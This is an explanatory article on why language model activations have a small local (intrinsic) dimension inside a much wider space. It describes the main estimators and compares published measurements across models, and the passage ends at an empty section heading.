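# Why language model activations have few local dimensions in a much larger space

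## What it means for activations to be low-dimensional

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. For each piece, the network holds a fixed-length list of numbers, often several thousand, which it revises many times before it outputs a prediction. Yet researchers using standard methods estimate that, within a small neighbourhood of any one list, such lists vary in only about ten to a few dozen independent ways. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the gap, but none is generally accepted.

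### From text to activations

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. This vector, the vocabulary embedding, is the same wherever the token occurs. A stack of layers then adjusts it to the context. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token's vector at a time.

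Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so the vector after any layer is the vocabulary embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, writes it, for the token at position $i$, roughly as

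$$h_i^{(0)} = e_{x_i} + p_i, \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \Delta_{\text{attn}}^{(\ell)} + \Delta_{\text{ff}}^{(\ell)}$$

Here $e_{x_i}$ is the vocabulary embedding, $p_i$ is a vector that marks the position, and the two $\Delta$ terms are the updates from attention and from the feed-forward part. (Many newer models handle position inside attention and have no $p_i$.) The vector $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the model's activation, or hidden state, for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

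An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, just as three numbers specify a point in a room. The number of coordinates is called the ambient dimension. The model's designers choose it, and it usually stays the same from the first layer to the last. GPT-2 small, a much-studied model from 2019, has 768 coordinates, models with around seven billion parameters often have 4,096, and Elhage and colleagues put the largest in the tens of thousands. The ambient dimension describes the space available to activations but doesn't show which part of it they occupy.

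To measure the dimension of a model's activations, researchers run the model on many texts and collect the activations at one layer into a point cloud. For example, *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) uses sets of 10,000 text passages, each 20 tokens long. It keeps the last token's activation from each passage, because only that activation can carry information about the whole passage. A cloud made from all the tokens of a single document could well have a different dimension.

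### Counting directions across the whole cloud

The simplest way to measure a cloud is with straight lines. Find the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to it, and carry on until no directions remain. This is principal component analysis. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ of the cloud's covariance matrix, and dividing each by their total gives the shares $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

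$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

If $m$ directions carry equal variance and the others carry none, the formula gives exactly $m$. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to follow models through training.

When variance differs across directions, the number of dimensions depends on how they are counted. For example, a solid, bell-shaped cloud in 50 dimensions might have 90% of its variance along one direction and the other 10% split evenly among the remaining 49. Its effective rank is about 2.0. The participation ratio, another common measure, is the square of the summed eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, which gives 1.2. Counting the directions needed to reach 90% of the variance gives 1, and raising the threshold to 99% gives 46. Two papers can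 therefore report very different linear dimensions for similar activations simply because they used different measures, so comparing their results requires checking which measure each used.

### Counting directions near one point

Local dimension ignores the overall spread. Pick one activation and look only at those closest to it: in how many independent directions do they lie? One way to make this exact is to draw a small ball around the point and watch how fast it fills as it grows. On a curve, doubling the radius takes in about twice as many points, and on a flat sheet about four times as many. In $d$ dimensions the factor is $2^d$, which is already about a thousand when $d$ is 10. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, give the formal version, the pointwise dimension:

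$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

where $B(x,r)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around $x$ and $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the share of the data distribution inside it. The limit needs ever smaller balls, and a finite sample runs out of points long before that, so every practical estimate rests on a choice of scale. Papers on language models usually call the quantity intrinsic dimension, and most report one figure per layer, pooled over all the points in the cloud.

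### A curve and many sheets

A closed curve shows how far apart these counts can be. Let an angle $\theta$ run once around a circle, and give each point 50 coordinates:

$$(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos 2\theta,\ \sin 2\theta,\ \dots,\ \cos 25\theta,\ \sin 25\theta)$$

The angle alone determines the point, and a short enough stretch of the curve is nearly straight, so the local dimension is 1. But the curve keeps turning into new directions, so no flat 49-dimensional space contains it. If the angles are evenly spread, all 50 coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated, so the effective rank is exactly 50. Someone who has the points but not the formula that generates them needs 50 numbers to record each one.

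Neuroscientists make the same distinction in recordings of brain cells. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) describes cells in mice that track head direction. The cells' joint activity forms a ring, so one variable describes it, but the ring twists through many more than two dimensions.

Language models contain curves of this kind too. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, which depends on the number of characters since the last line break. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95% of their variance. When the researchers replaced the part of an activation along those six directions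 with the average for a different count, the model's line breaks changed, so the model uses the curve. The curve captures only how activations vary with the count. Averaging removed everything else that varies from token to token, and the local dimension of the full activations is well above 1.

A set of flat sheets, like a curved surface, can have a small local dimension and a large span. In 50 dimensions, the points with at most two nonzero coordinates form 1,225 such sheets, one for each pair of coordinates. Almost everywhere on a sheet, one can move in only two independent directions without leaving the set, so the local dimension is 2. (The exceptions are the points where sheets cross, and a small random shift of each sheet would remove these crossings.) Together the sheets span all 50 dimensions. If all pairs are equally common and the values are spread evenly around zero, the effective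 rank is again 50. To specify a point, one needs two numbers and which sheet it is on.

| Example | Ambient dimension | Effective rank | Local dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed curve | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 1,225 flat sheets | 50 | 50 | 2 |
| Solid cloud, 90% of variance in one direction | 50 | about 2 | 50 |

The solid cloud in the last row is very thin in 49 of its directions, but at a small enough scale its points can vary in all of its directions. A set of points can therefore have a low effective rank and a high local dimension, or the reverse.

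Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated that activations in the last hidden layer of an image classifier had a local dimension of about 18, although it took about 200 linear directions to capture 90% of their variance. They then generated artificial Gaussian data with the same covariance, so that it matched the activations in every linear measure. The same estimator gave this data a dimension about a hundred times higher, so the low estimate for the real activations must come from structure that the covariance doesn't capture.

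### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a shape, possibly curved, that looks flat up close and has the same number of directions at every point. A circle is a manifold of dimension 1, and the surface of a ball has dimension 2. The manifold hypothesis is that high-dimensional data tend to lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension.

The idea of low-dimensional structure began as a claim about data. In *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013) say that such structure in data like speech, images and genomes typically comes from physical constraints. A photograph has as many coordinates as pixels, but if only the camera and the lamp move between photographs of an object, a few numbers determine each whole picture. They also cite a study that found that image patches of three by three pixels lie near a two-dimensional surface in a nine-dimensional space.

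Ansuini and colleagues then asked the same question about the activations inside image networks, and *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reported low-dimensional manifolds in the activations of language models such as BERT. Mabrok states a strong form of the hypothesis for language models, that at each layer, every activation any input could produce lies on one smooth, connected manifold whose dimension is far below the model's width. We would expect something like this for photographs because they vary with the positions of the camera and lamp, but text has no camera or lamp, so it needs a different explanation.

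The sheets don't fit that strong form, but they do fit a looser one, the union of manifolds hypothesis. It holds that the data lie on several separate manifolds whose dimensions can differ. The usual hypothesis is the special case in which all the dimensions are equal. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) states the looser hypothesis and tests it on collections of images. If a layer's activations lie on several such manifolds, a single local dimension for the whole layer is a kind of average, and it may not match the dimension of any of them.

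### Anisotropy

Anisotropy is the uneven use of directions. Some papers measure it by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Cai and colleagues describe most activations as lying within a narrow cone, so that even unrelated ones have a high cosine similarity. Others, including Li and colleagues, look for covariance eigenvalues that fall off steeply, which means a few directions carry most of the variance. Both measures describe the whole set of activations rather than its local dimension. For example, the closed curve above has no anisotropy by either measure, but its local dimension is 1.

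### The puzzle

The first half of the question is why there are so few local dimensions. Cheng and colleagues found on the order of ten in five models of width 4,096, and wider models do not seem to have more. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024), Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues compared models of many widths. The number of linear directions needed to explain 99% of the variance grew in proportion to the width, while the local dimension stayed at around ten.

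Activations have few local dimensions, but the model still uses a much wider space. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) compressed the activations of six models into fewer coordinates, expanded them again, and had each model make its predictions from the result. Keeping perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, within 5% of its normal value required 70% to 90% of the full width.

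The curve and the sheets show that the two findings can both be true. The second is still surprising, because a flexible enough encoder could in principle reduce every point on the closed curve to a single number. Some of Quemy's encoders could follow curved shapes, yet they needed as many coordinates as the straight-line ones. A better encoder might need fewer, since this kind of method can only give an upper limit on the number required.

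For any proposed explanation, we need to know whether it accounts for the few local dimensions, the much larger space they occupy, or only unevenly spread variance, as in the solid cloud. Lee and colleagues propose an explanation based on language itself, in which a few rules and a finite stock of words generate an unlimited number of sentences. Li and colleagues focus on training. In the models they followed, the activations collapsed onto a few directions at the very start, then spread over many more, and later concentrated their variance again. Anisotropy is another possible explanation, since a few dominant directions could obscure the rest. Cheng and colleagues connect the dimension to the processing done in each layer, because it rises and falls with depth. Another proposal is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has coordinates by giving them nearly perpendicular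 directions and using only a few at a time, much as each point on the sheets uses two coordinates out of 50. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the usual estimators do not track the true dimension of activations. If they are right, we need to reinterpret the low estimates before trying to explain them.

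## How local dimension is estimated and what has been found

Researchers estimate the local dimension around each activation by finding its nearest neighbours, however far away they are, and comparing their distances. They don't limit the search to a very small ball around the activation because such a ball nearly always contains no other activations.

### Dimension from two distances

In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$, as long as the points are about equally dense throughout the ball. Take one activation and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Only one other point, the nearest neighbour, lies inside the ball of radius $r_2$, and if the density is even, that point is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The chance that it lies within $r_2/\mu$ of the centre is the smaller ball's share of the volume,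 $(r_2/\mu)^d / r_2^d$. This gives

$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > \mu\right) = \mu^{-d}$$

The density has cancelled out, and so has the unit of distance, which leaves $d$ as the only unknown. The formula also means that the logarithm of the ratio follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. Averaging the logarithms over all $n$ points and inverting gives the TwoNN estimator, which Facco and colleagues published in 2017:

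$$\hat d_{\text{TwoNN}} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln (r_{i,2}/r_{i,1})}$$

If the mean log ratio at some layer is 0.08, the estimated dimension is 1/0.08, or 12.5, and the second neighbour is typically about 8% farther away than the first. If the mean were 0.001, the estimate would be 1,000 and the second neighbour would be only 0.1% farther away. Points that filled all 4,096 dimensions evenly would have a mean of about 0.00024. In a high-dimensional ball, nearly all the volume lies close to the surface, so a point's nearest neighbours are all at almost the same distance from it. The estimates for language models are low because the distances from a real activation to its nearest neighbours differ much more.

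A single ratio is nearly useless for estimating dimension, because an exponential distribution's standard deviation equals its mean. Averaging $n$ ratios would reduce the relative error to about $1/\sqrt{n}$ if they were independent, which is 1% for 10,000 activations and 2.4% for 1,800. So when two studies of similar models report dimensions that differ by a factor of two, the cause is more likely to be their choice of points, layer or method than random sampling error.

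Some researchers fit the whole distribution of ratios instead of using its mean. Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, use the relation $-\ln(1-F(\mu)) = d \ln \mu$, where $F(\mu)$ is the fraction of points whose ratio is at most $\mu$. A plot of $-\ln(1-F(\mu))$ against $\ln \mu$ should be a straight line through the origin with slope $d$, and a bent line suggests that the assumptions have failed. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) starts from the same relation, and *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), an early application of TwoNN to large transformers, mentions both methods.

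### Using more neighbours

The same reasoning works for any number of neighbours. If the $k$-th neighbour is at distance $r_k$, the $k-1$ closer ones are spread evenly through the ball of that radius, and each $\ln(r_k/r_j)$ has an average of $1/d$ when taken over all of them. The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE), which Levina and Bickel proposed in 2004, averages these logarithms around a single point $x$ and inverts the result:

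$$\hat d_k(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \ln \frac{r_k(x)}{r_j(x)}\right]^{-1}$$

With $k = 2$, this estimator is TwoNN applied to a single point. A larger $k$ makes the estimate at each point less noisy, but it requires the density to be constant over a larger region.

The MLE gives one dimension per point, and researchers combine these in different ways. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) describes two methods, which are to average the dimensions directly or to average the log ratios first and then invert the result. If half the neighbourhoods in a cloud have a mean log ratio of 0.05 and the other half 0.20, their local dimensions are 20 and 5. Averaging the dimensions gives 12.5, while averaging the log ratios gives 0.125, which inverts to a dimension of 8. No neighbourhood in the cloud has either dimension. The gap between the two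 results grows as local dimension varies more across the cloud, so two papers that both report "the MLE" may have computed different quantities.

### GRIDE and the choice of scale

The nearest neighbours are also the ones most affected by noise. On a slightly rough sheet of paper, for example, points spread in two directions over a distance of a centimetre, but in three over distances smaller than the roughness. If activations have small random variations in many directions, an estimator that uses only the closest two neighbours could count those variations as dimensions. One remedy is to discard most of the points at random so that the remaining neighbours are farther apart, but this leaves less data for the estimate.

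GRIDE, which Denti and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps all the points and compares more distant neighbours. It takes the ratio $\mu = r_{n_2}/r_{n_1}$ of the distances to the $n_2$-th and $n_1$-th neighbours, usually with $n_2 = 2n_1$. If the density is constant, the ratio has the distribution

$$f(\mu) = C\,d\,\mu^{-n_1 d-1}\left(1-\mu^{-d}\right)^{n_2-n_1-1}$$

where $C$ depends only on $n_1$ and $n_2$ and makes the probabilities add up to one. There is generally no simple formula for the best $d$, so software searches for the value that makes the observed ratios most probable. Setting $n_1 = 1$ and $n_2 = 2$ reduces the expression to $d\,\mu^{-d-1}$, which is the TwoNN distribution again.

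For larger neighbourhoods, the typical ratio is close to $2^{1/d}$, because a ball in $d$ dimensions that holds twice as many points has a radius $2^{1/d}$ times as large. The ratio is about 1.057 in 12.5 dimensions and 1.0007 in 1,000.

Two papers define the scale $k$ differently, which makes comparisons between them easy to misread. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026), $k$ is the rank of the farther neighbour, so $k = 16$ compares the 8th and 16th neighbours. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024), $k$ is the rank of the nearer neighbour, so $k = 16$ compares the 16th and 32nd.

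Choosing the scale takes some judgment. If it is too small, noise can raise the estimate, and if it is too large, the neighbourhood may be curved or unevenly dense. Researchers usually try many scales and look for a range over which the estimate hardly changes. In Llama-3-8B, Doimo and colleagues found that the estimate rose until the nearer neighbour was the 16th, levelled off, and then fell, so they used the scales where it was level. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, tried scales up to the 256th neighbour and chose to compare the 2nd with the 4th. They had 1,024 points in each cloud and Doimo and colleagues had 9,181, so in both studies the neighbourhood out to the farther neighbour contains just under 0.4% of the points.

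Viswanathan and colleagues also tested the assumption of constant density and found that it held approximately out to about 20 neighbours. This supports their own choice of scale, but not the much larger neighbourhoods used in some other work. Osman and colleagues, for example, go up to the 512th neighbour in clouds of 10,000 points, which is about 5% of each cloud.

### Three kinds of point cloud

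All three estimators take a set of points and return a number, whose meaning depends on which activations are in the set. Researchers have used three main kinds of set.

Some studies take one activation from each of many prompts, at the last token, where the model has processed the whole text. The local dimension is then the number of independent ways the activation varies among texts that produce similar activations. Cheng and colleagues used this kind of point cloud, as did Janapati and Ji, who took 5,000 prompts from each dataset to keep the TwoNN estimate stable.

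The choice of prompts strongly affects the estimate. A set of exam questions is less varied than general text, and prompts in a question-and-answer format often end with the same word, such as "Answer:". Their last tokens then start from the same vocabulary embedding, so almost all the differences between them must come from attention. This may be why Doimo and colleagues found a dimension of only 2.5 after the first attention block of Llama-3-8B. Osman and colleagues showed that even in ordinary text, the estimate depends on how many different words the prompts end with.

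When a cloud is made from the activations for all the tokens of one text, each text has its own dimension. Viswanathan and colleagues ran the first 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 texts through four models of about seven or eight billion parameters. The points in each cloud share a subject and an author because they come from the same text, and each activation may contain information from earlier tokens. The dimension describes how varied the model's states are over a single text, and it can be compared between texts.

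Mabrok ran randomly chosen Wikipedia passages through each model and kept the activation at every token position, about 1,800 per layer. This sample comes closest to the set of activations that the manifold hypothesis describes. It is also the hardest to interpret, because an activation's nearest neighbour might come from the same sentence or from an unrelated passage that contains the same word.

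Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, had models work through school mathematics problems and built a cloud of the third kind from the activations, one for each token generated. In this cloud the dimension dips in the middle layers, while in last-token clouds it often peaks there.

Shuffling words shows even more clearly that the clouds measure different things. Viswanathan and colleagues cut each text into equal blocks and put the blocks in random order, shrinking the blocks until they were shuffling single tokens. The more they shuffled, the higher the peak dimension of the text's cloud rose. Cheng and colleagues had also shuffled their prompts, but the dimension of their last-token clouds fell.

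These results are compatible. The tokens of a coherent text share a subject, and earlier work that Viswanathan and colleagues cite suggests that activations with shared meaning have a lower dimension. Shuffling removes some of that shared meaning, so the cloud spreads in more directions. In a last-token cloud, each point represents a whole passage. A shuffled passage probably has less meaning for the activation to carry, which would leave fewer ways for passages to differ. The effect of shuffling on dimension therefore depends on which point cloud is measured.

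### The measurements

Mabrok measured six small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and widths from 768 to 2,048. Estimated with TwoNN, the highest dimension across each model's layers ranged from 19.2 to 22.1, or between 1% and 3% of the model's width. The MLE gave higher peaks for the same activations, from 23.1 to 29.8, and Mabrok attributes the difference to a known upward bias in small samples.

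These are the highest values across layers. In the smallest GPT-2, for example, the MLE falls from 23.1 at its peak to 11.2 at the last layer, so one could fairly say the model has a dimension of either 11 or 23.

Joshi and colleagues ran the largest survey by number of models, giving multiple-choice questions to 28 models with widths from 768 to 4,096. The questions covered grammar, news topics, film reviews, cause and effect, and academic subjects, and the survey also included simple templates such as arithmetic problems. They applied all three estimators to last-token clouds and report a range of about 5 to 37, which is wide because it pools models, tasks and layers. At each layer they measured both the activation and the feed-forward update before the model adds it to the activation. The dimension of the updates rises to a sharper peak than that of the activations, so part of the range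 may describe updates rather than activations.

Doimo and colleagues estimated the local dimension of activations on 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In Llama-3-8B, whose activation space has 4,096 dimensions, the local dimension peaked at 14 about halfway through the layers. Putting five solved examples before each question raised the peak to 16.5, and fine-tuning the model (training it further on questions of this type) raised it to 21.

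Janapati and Ji also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on MMLU questions but found the opposite ordering, with a lower dimension in the fine-tuned model than in the original model with examples in the prompt. They used TwoNN, while Doimo and colleagues used GRIDE at a larger scale, and the training sets and number of training rounds also differed. It isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement. The rough size of the estimates seems much more dependable than the ranking of two conditions that differ by a few dimensions, but papers often draw their conclusions from the ranking.

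*Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual texts have an average dimension of about 8 for scientific prose, 9 for encyclopedic writing and 10.5 for creative and opinion writing. Its main estimator uses a different principle, persistent homology. In its simplest form, the estimator joins all the points into one network with the shortest possible total length, and estimates the dimension from how that length grows as more points are added. On a line segment, extra points hardly change the total length. On a flat sheet, the length grows as the square root of the number of points $n$, and in $d$ dimensions it grows as $n^{(d-1)/d}$.

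The agreement between methods is useful evidence because this estimator doesn't rely on ratios of neighbour distances. Pedashenko and colleagues compared it with TwoNN, the MLE and another neighbour-based method on activations from three models. Every pair of estimates had a correlation above 0.45, though TwoNN differed most from the others. They report that most well-formed texts have dimensions between 5 and 15, but they had already removed from their main dataset any text that was shorter than 150 tokens, had an unstable estimate, or had an estimate outside the range 2 to 18. This filter would have hidden any group of texts with very high dimensions.

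Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, studied two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, as they reasoned step by step about law, science, mathematics and programming. Anderson summarises the local dimension as about 20 to 25, but the results for the eight combinations of model and subject range from 15 to 25. These estimates come from the final-layer activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model has written anything. They therefore belong with the other last-token measurements and do not measure how many dimensions a chain of reasoning moves through.

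| Study | Models and width | Point cloud | Estimator | Local dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mabrok | 6 models, 768 to 2,048 | About 1,800 tokens sampled from Wikipedia text | TwoNN | 19 to 22 at the peak layer |
| Mabrok | The same 6 models | The same tokens | MLE | 23 to 30 at the peak layer |
| Joshi and colleagues | 28 models, 768 to 4,096 | Last tokens of multiple-choice and template prompts | MLE, TwoNN, GRIDE | 5 to 37 over all layers |
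| Doimo and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 4,096 | Last tokens of 9,181 exam questions | GRIDE, 16th and 32nd neighbours | 2.5 after the first attention block, 14 at the peak |
| Pedashenko and colleagues | 3 models, hundreds to thousands | All tokens of one text | Persistent homology | About 8 to 10.5 on average, by genre |
| Anderson | Llama 8B and 70B, 4,096 and 8,192 | Last tokens of reasoning prompts | MLE, 10 neighbours | 15 to 25 at the final layer |

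The figures in the last column measure different quantities because the cloud, the layer and the scale vary between them. Changing any of these can change an estimate by a factor of two. Even so, nearly all the estimates lie between 5 and 40, in spaces with hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

### The effect of width

In Mabrok's results, local dimension grows much more slowly than width within each model family. If activations used every coordinate equally, doubling the width would double the local dimension. OPT's width grows from 768 to 2,048, a factor of 2.7, while its peak TwoNN estimate rises 7%, from 19.5 to 20.9. With the same increase in width, Pythia's peak rises 2%, from 21.7 to 22.1. GPT-2's width roughly doubles, and its peak rises 5%, from 19.2 to 20.2.

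The MLE estimates grow somewhat more, by 10% to 17% in the same three comparisons. The dimension therefore appears constant or slowly rising depending on the estimator. Pedashenko and colleagues also saw a slight rise with model size within a family, while Lee and colleagues, who compared many widths, found no clear rise. Even the fastest of these increases is far less than proportional to width, so the dimension falls steadily as a share of width.

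None of these studies varied width while keeping everything else fixed. Wider models usually also have more layers and parameters, and models in different families are trained on different text. The Pythia comparison is the best controlled, because its developers trained the whole family on the same data in the same order, and it shows the smallest increase in local dimension. Greater width could still raise the dimension while some other effect of size lowers it by a similar amount, but there is no particular reason to expect the two to cancel.

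### Models above ten billion parameters

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Osman and colleagues also included the 12-billion-parameter Pythia and found the same dependence on scale and word variety as in smaller models. Doimo and colleagues measured local dimension in Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, both with a width of 8,192. They plot the results without stating the values, and describe the pattern across layers as broadly similar to that of the smaller models, with a weaker peak in the Llama 2 family.

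Anderson's comparison is the most direct numerical test of whether local dimension grows with width. The 70-billion-parameter model is twice as wide as the 8-billion-parameter model, but the local dimension is between 15 and 25 in both. That is about 0.2% to 0.3% of the larger model's 8,192 coordinates. If the dimension had grown in proportion to width from Mabrok's 19.2 at width 768, it would be about 205 at width 8,192.

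The comparison has weaknesses. The range is wide enough to hide a real increase of 50% or more, the two models belong to slightly different releases, and the programming set has only 164 prompts, too few for a good estimate. The same paper's count of linear directions also looks doubtful. Anderson reports that exactly 501 directions capture 95% of the variance for law in the smaller model and for mathematics in both. Three identical counts from different conditions suggest that some setting in the calculation capped the number. Such a cap wouldn't directly affect the neighbour-based estimates, but it is a reason to replicate the study.

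Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, tested 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, a larger range than any of the local estimates cover. Guda isolated the part of the residual stream most closely tied to the model's next prediction and found that its effective dimension did not grow with model width. It stayed below 20 for prompts that call for a one-token answer.

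Guda measured the participation ratio, a linear measure of the whole cloud of activations, rather than local dimension. The method also limits each of the two main subspaces to 12 directions, which restricts how much growth it could have detected. The figure leaves out the rest of the residual stream, which grows with width and which the models need, since their output got worse when Guda interfered with it. The finding describes how much of the space is closely tied to the next token, and it can't confirm that local dimension stays low in large models.

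Researchers have estimated local dimension in models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the published numbers come from one model family and one research project. The developers of the most capable models keep the weights private, so outside researchers cannot collect the activations they would need to estimate local dimension in those models.

Within the range of widths that researchers have covered, the estimated local dimension is small and barely changes with width. This suggests a cause that narrow and wide models share. They learn to predict similar text, using similar layers and the same training objective, and any of these could limit the number of local directions. The shared cause could also be the measuring method. Researchers apply the same few estimators to a few thousand points at every width, and if those estimators cannot return a large value from so few points, the estimates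 would be low and nearly constant whatever the true dimension was.

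## Whether the estimates measure a real dimension

Schulte and Rügamer object to the size of the estimates, and also to drawing any conclusion about the true dimension from how the estimates rise and fall from layer to layer. They offer a theorem, a proof about finite vocabularies and several experiments, which differ a good deal in how much they show about language models.

### A theorem that the estimates seem to break

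A function is Lipschitz if, for some fixed number $L$, any two outputs are at most $L$ times as far apart as their inputs. Linear layers, the usual activation functions, normalisation and adding updates are all Lipschitz. Standard attention is Lipschitz only when its inputs are bounded, so for transformers the theorem holds on a bounded region.

A Lipschitz function $f$ cannot raise the pointwise dimension. To see why, take a ball of radius $r$ around a point $x$, holding a share $\mu(B(x,r))$ of the data. The function sends everything in that ball to within $Lr$ of $f(x)$, so the ball of radius $Lr$ around $f(x)$ holds at least as large a share of the outputs. Write $\nu$ for the distribution of the outputs. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\log(Lr)$, which is negative for small $r$, gives

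$$\frac{\log \nu(B(f(x),Lr))}{\log (Lr)} \le \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r + \log L}$$

As $r$ goes to zero, $\log r$ goes to minus infinity and $\log L$ becomes negligible in comparison. The left side of the inequality then becomes the dimension at $f(x)$, and the right side becomes the dimension at $x$. Applying this result to each layer in turn shows that the dimension cannot rise with depth. If the data lie on several separate manifolds, the same argument applies to each.

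Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 prompts from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B and kept the last token's activation at every layer. They applied GRIDE at six scales, from the first and second neighbours up to the 32nd and 64th. In all three models the estimated dimension rose through the early layers, as it does in many image networks. If an estimator were always too low by the same amount, its estimates would still rise and fall with the true dimension. Since the true dimension cannot rise, they conclude that the estimates do not track its changes either.

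### Exact dimension and dimension at a scale

Another of their proofs applies only to text. A model has a finite vocabulary and a prompt is a finite string of tokens, so one could in principle number all possible prompts. Each prompt produces one activation per layer and position, so the possible activations can be numbered too. Any activation that can occur has some positive probability $c$. A ball of radius $r$ around that activation therefore has a probability $\mu$ of at least $c$, however small $r$ is. As $r$ shrinks, $\log \mu$ never drops below $\log c$ while $\log r$ falls without limit. The ratio $\log \mu / \log r$ goes to zero, so every layer of every language model has an exact dimension of zero.

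This second result makes the first mostly uninformative. If the dimension is zero at every layer, the theorem guarantees only that zero does not exceed zero. Any positive estimate differs from the exact value, whether the estimates rise, fall or stay level across layers, and this would be true of any estimator that uses the gaps between real activations. A newspaper photograph similarly consists of separate dots of ink, but at any scale coarser than the dots it is a surface, and that is usually what we want to know. For activations too, the useful quantity is the dimension at a stated scale.

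At a fixed scale, a Lipschitz function can raise the dimension, because $\log L$ no longer drops out. For example, if 10,000 points are scattered over a strip one metre long and a hundredth of a millimetre wide, neighbours are typically about a tenth of a millimetre apart. That is ten times the width of the strip, so a nearest-neighbour estimate is close to 1. Stretching the width by a factor of 100,000 turns the strip into a square and raises the estimate to 2. The stretch is a Lipschitz function, and the region's exact dimension is 2 both before and after it, but each estimate is correct for the scale it measured. A layer that amplifies small differences between activations could raise the estimate in the same way.

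The theorem also does not cover last-token clouds, because it compares a layer's whole input with its output, and these clouds leave out the earlier positions that attention draws on. If every prompt ends with the same token, as with "Answer:", the cloud in these three models starts as a single point, with dimension zero, and spreads out in the first layer, so its dimension really does rise. Schulte and Rügamer propose, as a minimum requirement for any future estimator, that its estimates never rise across layers. On last-token clouds, that requirement would rule out an estimator that correctly measured this rise.

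### What moves the estimates from layer to layer

The same experiments are more useful for studying what affects the estimates. All three models keep 4,096 coordinates throughout, so width can't explain the changes. But distances between activations grow with depth, and in the early layers near and far neighbours move away by similar amounts. If the nearest neighbour is at distance 10 and the second at 11, the log of their ratio gives a dimension of about 10. Adding 10 to both distances raises the estimate to about 20.

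Schulte and Rügamer attribute the growing distances to the growing length of the activations. That can't be the whole explanation, because doubling the length of every activation would double every distance without changing the ratios between distances, so the estimates would stay the same. The activations must also be spreading out relative to one another.

They found that the estimates most closely match the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, which is the logarithm of the effective rank. Like the GRIDE estimate, this entropy rises in early layers and falls in later ones, and image networks behave similarly. They suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly variance is spread across straight-line directions, not the dimension of any manifold.

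The covariance could plausibly explain how the estimates change with depth, although the evidence is a comparison of curve shapes, and anything that makes prompts more distinguishable could raise both quantities. It is a much weaker explanation of why the estimates are low. The number of linear directions that Lee and colleagues counted grows with model width, while the local dimension does not. The Gaussian data of Ansuini and colleagues had the same covariance as the real activations but did not produce a low estimate. So the covariance may rise and fall with the local estimate, but it does not determine how large that estimate is.

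### Whether a few thousand points are enough

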